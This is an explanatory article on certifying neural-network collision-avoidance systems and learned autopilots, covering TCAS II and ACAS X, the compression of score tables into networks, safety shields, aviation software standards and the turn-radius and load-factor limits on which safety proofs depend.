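# Certifying neural collision-avoidance and autopilot controllers: speed, attitude and control limits in safety shields

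## Collision avoidance systems, neural controllers and shields

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft, predicts whether one is about to come dangerously close, and recommends or flies a manoeuvre to prevent it. It is the last layer of protection, after route planning and air traffic control, and acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. The systems that airlines are permitted to use today run on hand-written rules or a precomputed table. Since 2016, researchers have proposed replacing the table with a neural network, a function whose parameters a computer adjusts until its outputs match given examples or earn a high score. Other researchers train networks to fly the aircraft itself. Engineers cannot tell from inspecting such a network what it will do in every situation, so they add a shield, a simpler component that checks each command and replaces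 any that would lead to danger. Any guarantee about the network or the shield holds only within stated limits on speed, attitude (bank, pitch and heading) and control input.

### How TCAS II reaches an advisory

Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require an independent collision avoidance system on large aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) traces the history from those accidents to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which spread widely from the mid-1990s. TCAS II, the version on airliners, interrogates other aircraft's transponders, which are radio units that reply with the aircraft's identity and altitude. It does this once a second, or once every five seconds when the threat is low. It calculates range from the delay before the reply, reads altitude in rounded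 steps from the reply itself, and makes a rather poor estimate of bearing from differences in the signal at the antenna. It cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, according to GlobalSpec's summary of the TCAS II standard.

The threat logic then projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity. If the time to the closest point of approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set thresholds, TCAS II issues a traffic alert, which helps the crew to find the other aircraft by eye. At a more urgent level, it issues a resolution advisory (or simply an advisory), which is a recommended manoeuvre. These advisories are always vertical, partly because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally and because a climb or descent keeps them on their route.

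The logic chooses an advisory in two steps. It first simulates a standard climb and a standard descent by the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship), assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft (the intruder). It then picks the weakest manoeuvre in that direction that achieves a required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the better direction is down. "Do not climb" would leave less than 400 ft, but a descent at 1,500 ft/min would be enough, so the logic selects that rather than a descent at 2,500 ft/min.

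If the intruder also carries TCAS, the two aircraft have to move in opposite directions. The one with the lower transponder address chooses its direction first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". Pilots normally fly their advisories by hand, but some Airbus aircraft can follow them through the autopilot. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has sections on this capability and on automatic response in newer systems for uncrewed aircraft.

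Modelling work that Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 when both do and both crews respond. The benefit depends heavily on that response. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory. TCAS also produced more nuisance alerts as traffic grew. Engineers found its rules hard to repair because changing one parameter can shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

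### ACAS X and its table of scores

Around 2010, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation authority, began to support a successor called ACAS X. This family of systems includes ACAS Xa for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft, and variants for small drones and rotorcraft. ACAS X keeps the same sequence of surveillance, threat detection, advisory and response, but its surveillance uses more sources, including the satellite-derived positions that aircraft broadcast. The main change is in the logic that selects advisories. Designers specify which outcomes are bad and how aircraft tend to move, and an optimisation computes the best advisory for every situation.

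The optimisation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of successive decisions under uncertainty in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. For horizontal manoeuvres the state consists of the range to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That single number τ stands in for all the vertical motion and keeps the problem small enough to solve. There are five possible actions: "clear of conflict", and a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state, allowing for random accelerations by the intruder and slow reactions by the pilot. A reward function R imposes a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an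 advisory. From these parts the optimisation computes a score Q for taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ keeps the calculation stable. An advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the average score of what follows, assuming the system picks the best advisory at every later step. The computation starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards.

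A person writing rules would not have thought of some of the results. In a simplified vertical example by Katz and colleagues, the best choice when the intruder is very close is to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision by then. When two aircraft are flying level at almost the same height and there is still time to act, the optimal policy is to wait until it is clearer which of them will end up above.

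In flight, the computer only has to look up scores and compare them. Sensors are imprecise, so the tracker supplies several possible states, each with a weight, and the system issues the advisory with the highest weighted average score. The table stores a score for every advisory, rather than only the best advisory, because this averaging and encounters with several intruders both require the full scores.

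### Compressing the table into a network

The horizontal ACAS Xu optimisation produces a score table of hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrinks it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still take up over 2 GB. In 2016, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, proposed training a neural network on the table and carrying only the network. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen developed the idea further in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). They noted that modern hardware can hold 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and a representation under 120 MB would suit legacy units. Their network takes the seven state variables as input, returns five scores and occupies 2.4 MB. Decision trees,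 the best conventional alternative they found, still chose a different advisory from the table's in over 6% of states at sizes up to 100 MB.

A network trained to copy the score table can be accurate on average and still rank the two best advisories in the wrong order, because their scores are often nearly equal. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised an error more heavily when it lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. With this asymmetric penalty, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% with an ordinary squared error. It also did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency in simulated encounters, which the researchers attributed to the network smoothing the jumps between grid points. Even so, they acknowledged "significant certification concerns" in their 2016 paper.

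Parts of the ACAS X family were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source stand-ins, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Later papers abbreviate the names to HCAS and VCAS. Both systems aim to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

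| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter variables | Range, bearing, relative heading, both speeds, time to loss of vertical separation, previous advisory | Relative altitude, both vertical rates, time to loss of horizontal separation, previous advisory |
| Advisories | Clear of conflict; weak or strong turn, left or right | Clear of conflict; do not climb; do not descend; climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more; strengthened climb or descent to 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min or more |
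| Networks | 40, one for each pairing of previous advisory and time value | 9, one for each previous advisory |
| Simplification in the 2019 networks | Both speeds fixed | Intruder in level flight |

For VCAS, the networks cut storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB, a factor of about 12,000, and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. However, the table covers 39 vertical rates of the intruder and the networks cover only level flight, so the like-for-like reduction is roughly a factor of 300. HCAS and VCAS are research prototypes, which Julian and Kochenderfer call "notional examples", and they have since become the standard test cases for proving properties of neural controllers.

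### What the systems in service run on

The size of the ACAS Xu tables is a real obstacle on older hardware, but it does not show that ACAS Xa, which issues only vertical advisories, needs a neural network. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write that the new ACAS X system "cannot run on current avionics hardware". They compare the horizontal ACAS Xu table, which is over 2 GB, with the 512 MB of memory in the latest variants of one flight management computer. For an earlier version of ACAS Xa, however, Julian and colleagues reported in 2018 that conventional block compression of the tables was already adequate. A flight management computer is also a doubtful basis for comparison, because it handles navigation and performance planning, and collision avoidance normally has its own processor.

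The ACAS Xa standards provide manufacturers with the logic as published code and a numeric table, and their equipment looks up values in that table. Katz and colleagues mention neural compression only as recent research. ACAS Xa has also flown across the United States in a nine-month operational evaluation.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* added ACAS Xa to the international standards, effective 3 November 2022 (Xo is an add-on mode for special operations such as parallel approaches). A European Commission regulation (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, or with more than 19 passenger seats, to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, but exempts uncrewed aircraft. In April 2025 EUROCONTROL noted that no other ACAS X variant was approved for European airspace.

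The number of airliners flying with ACAS Xa is harder to establish. Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a September presentation for the FAA, that nobody had yet applied for certification under the FAA's ACAS Xa equipment order, in force since February 2020. The International Federation of Airworthiness has more recently described the system as "in the field today", replacing TCAS II as fleets renew their avionics. If both statements are right, the changeover is recent and probably far from complete. TCAS II chooses its advisories using rules and ACAS Xa uses a table, so neither relies on a neural network to choose them.

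### Autopilots that learn to fly

A collision-avoidance network chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, and a pilot or an ordinary autopilot flies the aircraft. A second kind of learned controller flies the aircraft directly. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning. The network controls a simulated aircraft and receives a numerical reward for good flying, such as holding a course or reaching a position, and a penalty for bad flying. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters over many attempts to increase the total reward.

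In the design most relevant here, the network commands roll rate and load factor several times a second. Roll rate is how fast the aircraft banks. Load factor is lift divided by weight, in g, and determines how hard the aircraft turns or pulls up. Together they fix the flight path at a given speed. In a steady level turn at bank angle φ and speed V, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the turn rate is g·tan φ/V, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The same turn advisory therefore requires a steeper bank at higher speed. A "strong" turn of 3° per second needs about 18° of bank at 200 ft/s and about 44° at 600 ft/s, where the load factor reaches 1.4 g.

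This second controller is harder to check. Engineers can compare a compressed table with the original entry by entry, but for a network trained by reinforcement learning they have only a reward that its designers hope captures what they wanted. Katz and colleagues write that reinforcement learning techniques for producing collision-avoidance logic without a table are often brittle and need careful tuning. An autopilot can also fail in more ways, such as banking too steeply, exceeding the load the wings can bear, or flying a working aircraft into the ground with no intruder nearby.

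### The shield

A shield limits the damage that a bad command can do without requiring anyone to understand the network that issued it. Engineers also call it a safety filter or run-time assurance. In outline:

```
learned controller ---> monitor ---> aircraft
                           ^
backup manoeuvre ----------+
```

At each step, the learned controller proposes a command. The monitor uses the aircraft's current speed, attitude and position to predict where that command would take the aircraft over the next moment, then checks whether the backup manoeuvre could still rescue it from there. If it could, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, it sends the backup manoeuvre instead. For example, if a learned autopilot is diving towards a low target, the backup might be to roll the wings level and pull up at a fixed load factor. The monitor has to step in while that pull-up would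 still clear the ground. Some shields make the smallest safe correction to the command instead of switching completely to the backup, which takes more mathematics but interferes less.

Shields are attractive because a proof needs to cover only the monitor, the backup manoeuvre and a model of the aircraft, however large or opaque the network is. But the shield relies on every assumption in that model. If the real aircraft rolls more slowly than the model, or cannot pull the load factor that the backup manoeuvre requires, the monitor will let through commands that it should have stopped.

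Christensen and colleagues propose a closely related design. Their "Safety Net" stores the table's answer for every grid point where the network gets it wrong, and a check module looks in that store before using the network. This guards against disagreement with the table but does not predict the aircraft's motion, so it is only as safe as the table. The memory saving is also open to question. Their VCAS version takes 222.83 MiB, while a plain list of the best advisory at each of the 36.5 million grid points, at one byte each, would fit in about 35 MiB. They estimate that a more compact file format would reduce their version to 20 MiB.

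### Proved and approved

Papers on neural controllers use the word "certified" in two senses. One is a mathematical proof that a model of the system cannot reach a bad state under stated assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that, with their prototype networks, no modelled encounter could end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as long as both aircraft kept within assumed bounds on their motion. When they relaxed the bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

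A system is approved when an aviation authority accepts it for use, a decision that covers equipment and people as well as logic. For collision avoidance in the United States, industry committees first agree on a performance standard. The FAA then issues an order specifying how to build units to that standard. Applicants who want to install a unit on a particular aircraft type must satisfy further guidance, such as the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017). Pilots and controllers have additional rules to follow. The three and a half years without an application for ACAS Xa show that these steps are separate.

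Authorities can approve a collision avoidance system without a mathematical proof. The evidence that Katz and colleagues describe for TCAS and ACAS Xa consists mainly of simulated encounters, flight tests and monitoring in service, which cover only a sample of the possible situations. A proof would not be enough for approval either, because an authority must also consider matters outside the model. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet collided head-on over Brazil. According to Maggard, the Embraer's pilots had not recognised that their transponder and TCAS were not operating, and neither aircraft received an advisory. Even a flawless proof of the avoidance logic would not have prevented this. The FAA has since put more weight on warning the crew when the system stops working, and it classes a missing advisory as a hazardous failure.

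## Why testing alone cannot clear a flight-critical network

The evidence an authority expects depends on how much harm a system could do. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the rule is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how a manufacturer can comply. Engineers list the failure conditions, which are the ways faults could affect the aircraft and the people in it. They assign each one a severity class and show that it is rare enough for that class. DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, then determines how thoroughly they must develop and check the code.

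| Severity of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual software level | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A | Every statement, decision and condition |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B | Every statement and decision |
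| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D | No set amount |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | No set amount |

The Level A test is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each condition in a compound decision, the tests must show that changing that condition alone changes the outcome. If the code commands a climb when the intruder is below and closing, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

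A single failure, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic failure condition. The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from an overall target of one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, which the International Federation of Airworthiness divides among about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they do not consider the target unreasonable.

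Nobody has to show that Level A software meets this number. Hardware wears out at a measurable rate, but a software fault is present from the first day and appears whenever the right input arrives. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for a complex system and instead allows "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, criticised this arrangement for demanding a very low failure probability but accepting a method that cannot demonstrate it. *Design for Validation* reports that when the Airbus A320 brought flight-critical digital controls into airline service, the head of avionics at the British authority that had certified it conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software.

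### Three billion hours without a failure

Testing alone would take far too long to fill this gap. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, the test has to be long enough that a system exactly at that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

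Testing alone would require about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to log them. Katz and colleagues put all the world's jet transport flying at a little over 75 million hours a year, so even the entire world fleet would need about 40 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers repair the software or retrain the network, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

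Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the original argument against relying on testing alone in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed that a program receives K inputs an hour, each with probability p of triggering a failure, so the chance of failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). If a program just meets a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, it will run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

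They also checked whether engineers could extrapolate from a debugging record, in which a program becomes more reliable with each repair. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because debugging removes the frequent faults early and leaves ever rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

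The argument is weaker for a system that receives few inputs and can be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could meet the same requirement in 1.3 years. But a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, or about 10¹⁴ in 3 billion hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

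A bank of graphics processors could run 10¹⁴ evaluations of a small neural network in days, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Engineers would also need test inputs that occur as often as they do in real flight, and a reliable way to decide whether each of the 10¹⁴ answers was right. Littlewood and Strigini argued that in simulated testing generally, doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging answers come to limit confidence as the number of tests grows.

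### What prior evidence and architecture can change

Bayesian statistics can take into account what engineers know about a system before they test it. In a simple version, the prior evidence counts as b hours of failure-free running, and b plus the test time t must total 3 billion hours. A record of similar systems that counts as a million hours barely reduces t. To shorten the test much, the prior evidence has to count as billions of hours, and somebody has to justify that figure.

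Engineers can also look for evidence that the software has no dangerous fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of this the "probability of perfection", and argue that proofs and careful development are evidence for it rather than for a particular failure rate. If engineers are justifiably 90% sure that the software has no such fault, the chance of any failure over the fleet's life is at most 10%. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives the same chance for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, but this approach doesn't require billions of hours of testing. However, being 90% sure there is no fault doesn't limit how often a fault would cause failures if one does exist. Ordinary testing helps here because it is good at exposing frequent failures.

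How much redundancy helps depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million executions. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together about 3 times in 10¹² executions, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution a second. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. There is no reason to expect neural networks to do better, since networks trained on the same score table share its gaps. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) treat it as an open question how different the data, structure and starting weights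 must be before two networks count as dissimilar.

A shield relies on a different sort of redundancy, pairing a complex component with one simple enough to prove correct. Danger then requires both a bad command from the controller and a fault in the shield, so its probability is at most the product of the two. About 300,000 failure-free hours of testing can show that the controller issues a dangerous command less than once in 100,000 hours. If the chance that the shield has any relevant fault is 1 in 10,000, the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. That 1 in 10,000 is very hard to achieve, because relevant faults include a wrong model of how the aircraft rolls or pulls up. If the chance is 1 in 100, the product rises to 10⁻⁷ per hour. The calculation also omits the risk that the shield overrides a good command with a harmful one, which needs separate evidence.

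### Code coverage and the weights

DO-178C does not depend on failure-free hours, so a network might seem able to avoid the problem by meeting the standard's coverage and tracing requirements. Coverage is easy to achieve but shows very little. The program for one layer of a typical network looks like this:

```
for each unit j:
    total = bias[j] + sum of (weight[j][i] * input[i]) over all i
    output[j] = total if total > 0, otherwise 0
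```

The same few lines of code run for every unit, with the weights read from a data file. The code has one decision with one condition, so a handful of inputs can achieve full MC/DC coverage of the layer. A network with random weights would reach the same coverage as a trained one. Coverage is useful for ordinary software because each branch usually corresponds to a behavior the programmer intended, but in a network the distinctions between behaviors lie in the weights.

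Some researchers have proposed measuring test coverage by counting how many units become active. Luettig and colleagues report that studies have found this a poor substitute for code coverage, because units do not correspond to behaviours as lines of code do. A network with 300 units of the kind above has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰. A test set can switch every unit on and off while covering almost none of these combinations.

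One case study used a small network to identify the colour of an LED plugged into an aircraft computer from its electrical response. The network was perfect on its training and validation data, but it misidentified every motor and every empty socket, mostly with full confidence, and recognised only 83.3% of aged LEDs. A second network, added to reject unfamiliar devices, caught the motors and empty sockets but accepted a different type of green LED that behaved like a blue one. The surrounding program was the same throughout, so measuring its code coverage would not have revealed these errors.

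Tracing requirements through a network is harder still. From Level C upwards, engineers refine system requirements into software requirements and then into detailed requirements for the code, and link each to the code and tests that satisfy it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this link between behaviour and written requirements as the foundation of software certification. No weight in a network corresponds to a requirement such as "turn left when a slower intruder is ahead and to the right", because every weight influences many situations. Two training runs can also produce similar behaviour from quite different weights. Luettig and colleagues suggest that the training data takes the place of the detailed requirements, but acknowledge that this leaves a gap between what engineers specify and what the network does. Regulators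 are drafting AI-specific rules partly to deal with this gap.

ACAS Xa has part of the same problem, because tests of its lookup code reveal little about the table. However, each table entry has a definite meaning, engineers can recompute it from the optimisation, and changing it affects only nearby states. A single network weight has no such meaning, and changing it can alter advisories across the whole range of encounters.

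### Judging a last layer by its risk ratio

The billion-hour argument applies most directly to a learned autopilot, which controls the aircraft throughout the flight and can cause a crash by itself. Collision avoidance is the last layer and acts only when everything before it has failed. For this kind of protective system, Littlewood and Strigini recommend a probability of failure on demand rather than a failure rate per hour.

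The internationally accepted measure for collision avoidance is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it)

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90% of the risk. The estimated ratio for TCAS is about 0.12 when one aircraft carries it and 0.016 when both do and both crews respond. The measure counts NMACs instead of collisions because a simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be actual collisions.

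The FAA classes an incorrect or misleading advisory as hazardous rather than catastrophic, which normally leads to a lower software level, Level B, and a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 30 million hours, or ten years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft. That is a hundredth of the earlier figure but still far too long to wait before approval. The hazardous classification may not suit an uncrewed aircraft that follows every advisory automatically, because it has no pilot to reject a bad one.

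To estimate the ratio, engineers need realistic encounters. Katz and colleagues describe models that researchers built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One statistical network generates the starting positions and speeds of both aircraft, and another generates their movements moment to moment. Both preserve relationships in the data, such as aircraft flying faster at higher altitudes. Engineers then simulate each encounter with and without the system. If 1 in 100 encounters would end in an NMAC without the system and 1 in 1,000 with it, a million encounters produce about 1,000 NMACs with the system on, enough to estimate the rate to within about 3%.

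Importance sampling can estimate how often rare failures occur with far fewer runs than sampling encounters at their true frequency. Engineers generate dangerous encounters more often, then correct the average by multiplying each result by the ratio of the encounter's true probability to its probability in the biased sample. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

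Flight tests check whether the simulator is realistic. ACAS Xa's developers flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed performance problems and gave them data to correct their models. The later operational evaluation led to changes in the system's traffic alerts and tracker.

### What simulation leaves open and what DO-333 accepts

Simulation gives good evidence of a network's average performance over the modelled encounters, but much weaker evidence about a small group of states in which the network gives the wrong advisory. If a certain failure never occurs in N encounters, we can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N. Ten million clean runs could easily miss an error that occurs once in 100 million encounters. Importance sampling helps if the biased sample includes the states where the network fails, but engineers may not know which states those are.

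The risk ratio is also an average, so it can look good even when a system prevents ten NMACs and causes a new one. It depends on the traffic too, which changes over the years. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data to build an encounter model without relying on expert judgement.

A proof can cover every state within its assumptions, and aviation already has a way to accept one. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows a manufacturer to replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis. The notation must have a precise meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it could be false. The manufacturer must justify every assumption and, where the analysis tool replaces other checks, qualify the tool. It must also still run some tests on the actual aircraft computer. These tests matter for networks because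 a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold once the computer rounds each result.

Researchers can already prove properties of small collision-avoidance networks, so soundness is not the main difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves. DO-333 also sets a condition that is hard to meet for networks. When formal analysis replaces tests whose coverage would normally be measured, the manufacturer must show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. Proving ten sensible properties of a network does not establish how it behaves where those properties do not apply. If the network is a compressed score table, the original table specifies the right answer at each grid point but not between grid points. An autopilot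 trained by reinforcement learning has no such table, so engineers would have to write the complete requirements themselves.

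## Setting the speed, attitude and control limits

A proof that an aircraft will avoid a collision has to cover every situation its assumptions allow, and if they allow any speed at all, it cannot succeed. Suppose a sensor detects an intruder at distance D, the two aircraft close at speed c, and the ownship needs t seconds to get out of the way. It can escape only if

c · t ≤ D

A better sensor increases D, but a high enough closing speed will still violate the inequality, so the proof requires an upper limit on speed.

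Unlimited control causes the opposite problem. An aircraft that could turn instantly could wait until it was about to touch the danger zone and then veer away, so the escape time t would be close to zero and almost every state would count as safe. A safety proof based on this model would be correct for the model but worthless for a real aircraft. It would also be much easier to produce. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a shield flown on a modified F-16, notes that engineers have systematic ways to build a control-invariant set when control is unlimited, but that the task becomes "quite difficult" when control is bounded. A control-invariant set is a set of states in which the aircraft can stay forever using the control it has.

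A safety proof that assumes unlimited control no longer holds if engineers cap the commands afterwards, because the aircraft may then make only part of the correction the proof relies on. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) designed a shield without command limits and tuned it so that its commands stayed reasonable in simulation. They point out that capping the commands, or relaxing the safety condition to fit a cap, would lose the formal guarantee.

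### Relative heading and the aircraft's own attitude

"Orientation" can mean two things in this field, and they need different treatment. One is relative heading, the angle between the two aircraft's directions of flight. Together with range and bearing, it describes the geometry of the encounter, and it affects how fast the aircraft approach each other. Two aircraft flying at 200 ft/s close at 400 ft/s when they meet head-on and at about 283 ft/s when they are on a collision course at right angles. Relative heading needs no limit because a model can cover the full circle, as HCAS does.

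An aircraft's attitude determines how it can manoeuvre. An aeroplane turns by banking, which tilts its lift to one side. In the model that Molnar and colleagues use, an aircraft with its wings level has no turning rate. Their first shield took account of position and velocity but not bank, so it could only change speed and pitch. When the simulated aircraft approached a vertical boundary it must not cross, the shield commanded it to slow to a stop in front of the boundary, which an aeroplane cannot do in flight. The researchers then built a version that included the bank angle, and it turned the aircraft away.

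HCAS does not model attitude. Its networks receive the relative heading but not the ownship's bank, and its motion model assumes that a new turn rate takes effect immediately. The model can switch from a 3° per second left turn to a 3° per second right turn between one second and the next. At 200 ft/s, that means rolling from 18° of left bank to 18° of right bank. An aircraft that rolls at 10° per second would need 3.6 seconds and would still be turning left for the first half of the roll. A proof that uses this model has to account for the delay separately.

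### Turn radius and load factor

In a level turn at bank angle φ, the vertical part of the lift L supports the weight W, and the horizontal part pulls the aircraft round a circle of radius R:

L cos φ = W

L sin φ = (W/g) · V²/R

Dividing the second equation by the first removes both lift and weight:

tan φ = V²/(gR), so R = V²/(g tan φ)

The first equation also gives the load factor directly:

n = L/W = 1/cos φ

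Rogers (2001), in *Turning Performance*, stresses that the turn radius depends only on speed and bank angle, so a Piper Cub and a Boeing 747 at the same speed and bank turn with the same radius. The formula gives an infinite radius with the wings level and a radius of zero at 90° of bank, but no aircraft can hold a level turn at 90° because the load factor would be infinite. A load factor limit therefore limits the bank angle and, at a given speed, sets the smallest turn radius.

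| Bank | Load factor | Increase in stall speed | Radius at 200 ft/s | Radius at 400 ft/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.04 g | 2% | 4,640 ft | 18,560 ft |
| 30° | 1.15 g | 7% | 2,150 ft | 8,610 ft |
| 45° | 1.41 g | 19% | 1,240 ft | 4,970 ft |
| 60° | 2.00 g | 41% | 720 ft | 2,870 ft |
| 66.4° | 2.50 g | 58% | 540 ft | 2,170 ft |

Doubling the speed quadruples the turn radius at the same bank angle. As the bank angle increases, the load factor rises slowly at first and then steeply. Going from 15° to 30° of bank more than halves the radius and adds 0.12 g, while going from 60° to 66.4° reduces it by only a quarter and adds 0.5 g.

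Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* gives the radius at the bottom of a wings-level pull-up as V²/(g(n − 1)). The formula subtracts 1 from the load factor n because 1 g of the lift supports the aircraft's weight. This radius determines how high above the ground a shield has to begin recovering from a dive.

### When the aircraft has to start turning

Consider an aircraft flying straight towards the centre of a fixed circular zone with a radius of r = 500 ft, the horizontal distance that defines an NMAC. When the aircraft is d feet from the centre of the zone, it begins a level turn of radius R. The centre of its turning circle lies R feet to one side, so the distance between the two centres is √(d² + R²). The circles stay apart if this distance is at least R + r:

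d² + R² ≥ (R + r)²

d ≥ √(2Rr + r²)

At 200 ft/s and 30° of bank, R is about 2,150 ft and the aircraft must start turning at least 1,550 ft from the centre. At 400 ft/s, R is about 8,610 ft and the distance is 2,980 ft. Flying straight at the centre is the worst case, because an aircraft approaching off-centre can turn towards the nearer side and needs less room. An aircraft that meets the condition can also remain safe indefinitely by circling without entering the zone.

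As the turn radius shrinks towards zero, d falls to 500 ft, so the aircraft can wait until it reaches the edge. At a fixed bank, d grows almost in proportion to speed, so no fixed warning distance is enough for every speed.

The calculation so far assumes that the aircraft is already banked when it starts to turn. At a roll rate of 10° per second, it needs three seconds to reach 30°. A simple and safe allowance is to treat the aircraft as flying straight for those three seconds, which adds 600 ft at 200 ft/s. Because the aircraft turns nearly 8° while rolling, a closer estimate of the added distance is about 315 ft. If a pilot takes five seconds to respond, as TCAS II assumes, the aircraft covers another 1,000 ft before it begins to roll.

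| Speed and turn | Turn radius | Start distance, already banked | With roll-in | With roll-in and pilot delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ft/s, 30° bank | 2,150 ft | 1,550 ft | 2,150 ft | 3,150 ft |
| 400 ft/s, 30° bank | 8,610 ft | 2,980 ft | 4,180 ft | 6,180 ft |
| 200 ft/s, 3° per second (18° bank) | 3,820 ft | 2,020 ft | 2,380 ft | 3,380 ft |

For the first aircraft, the delays account for more than half the total distance. Assuming that the pilot responds at once would therefore cause a larger error than using a slightly wrong bank angle.

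The ownship has to start turning even farther away if it is avoiding a moving intruder instead of a fixed zone. Suppose the intruder flies straight towards the ownship at 200 ft/s and the two must stay 500 ft apart. An ownship that can turn at 30° of bank immediately then has to start when the intruder is about 2,960 ft away, compared with 1,550 ft for the fixed zone. The ownship needs a little over seven seconds to move aside, and the intruder covers nearly 1,500 ft in that time.

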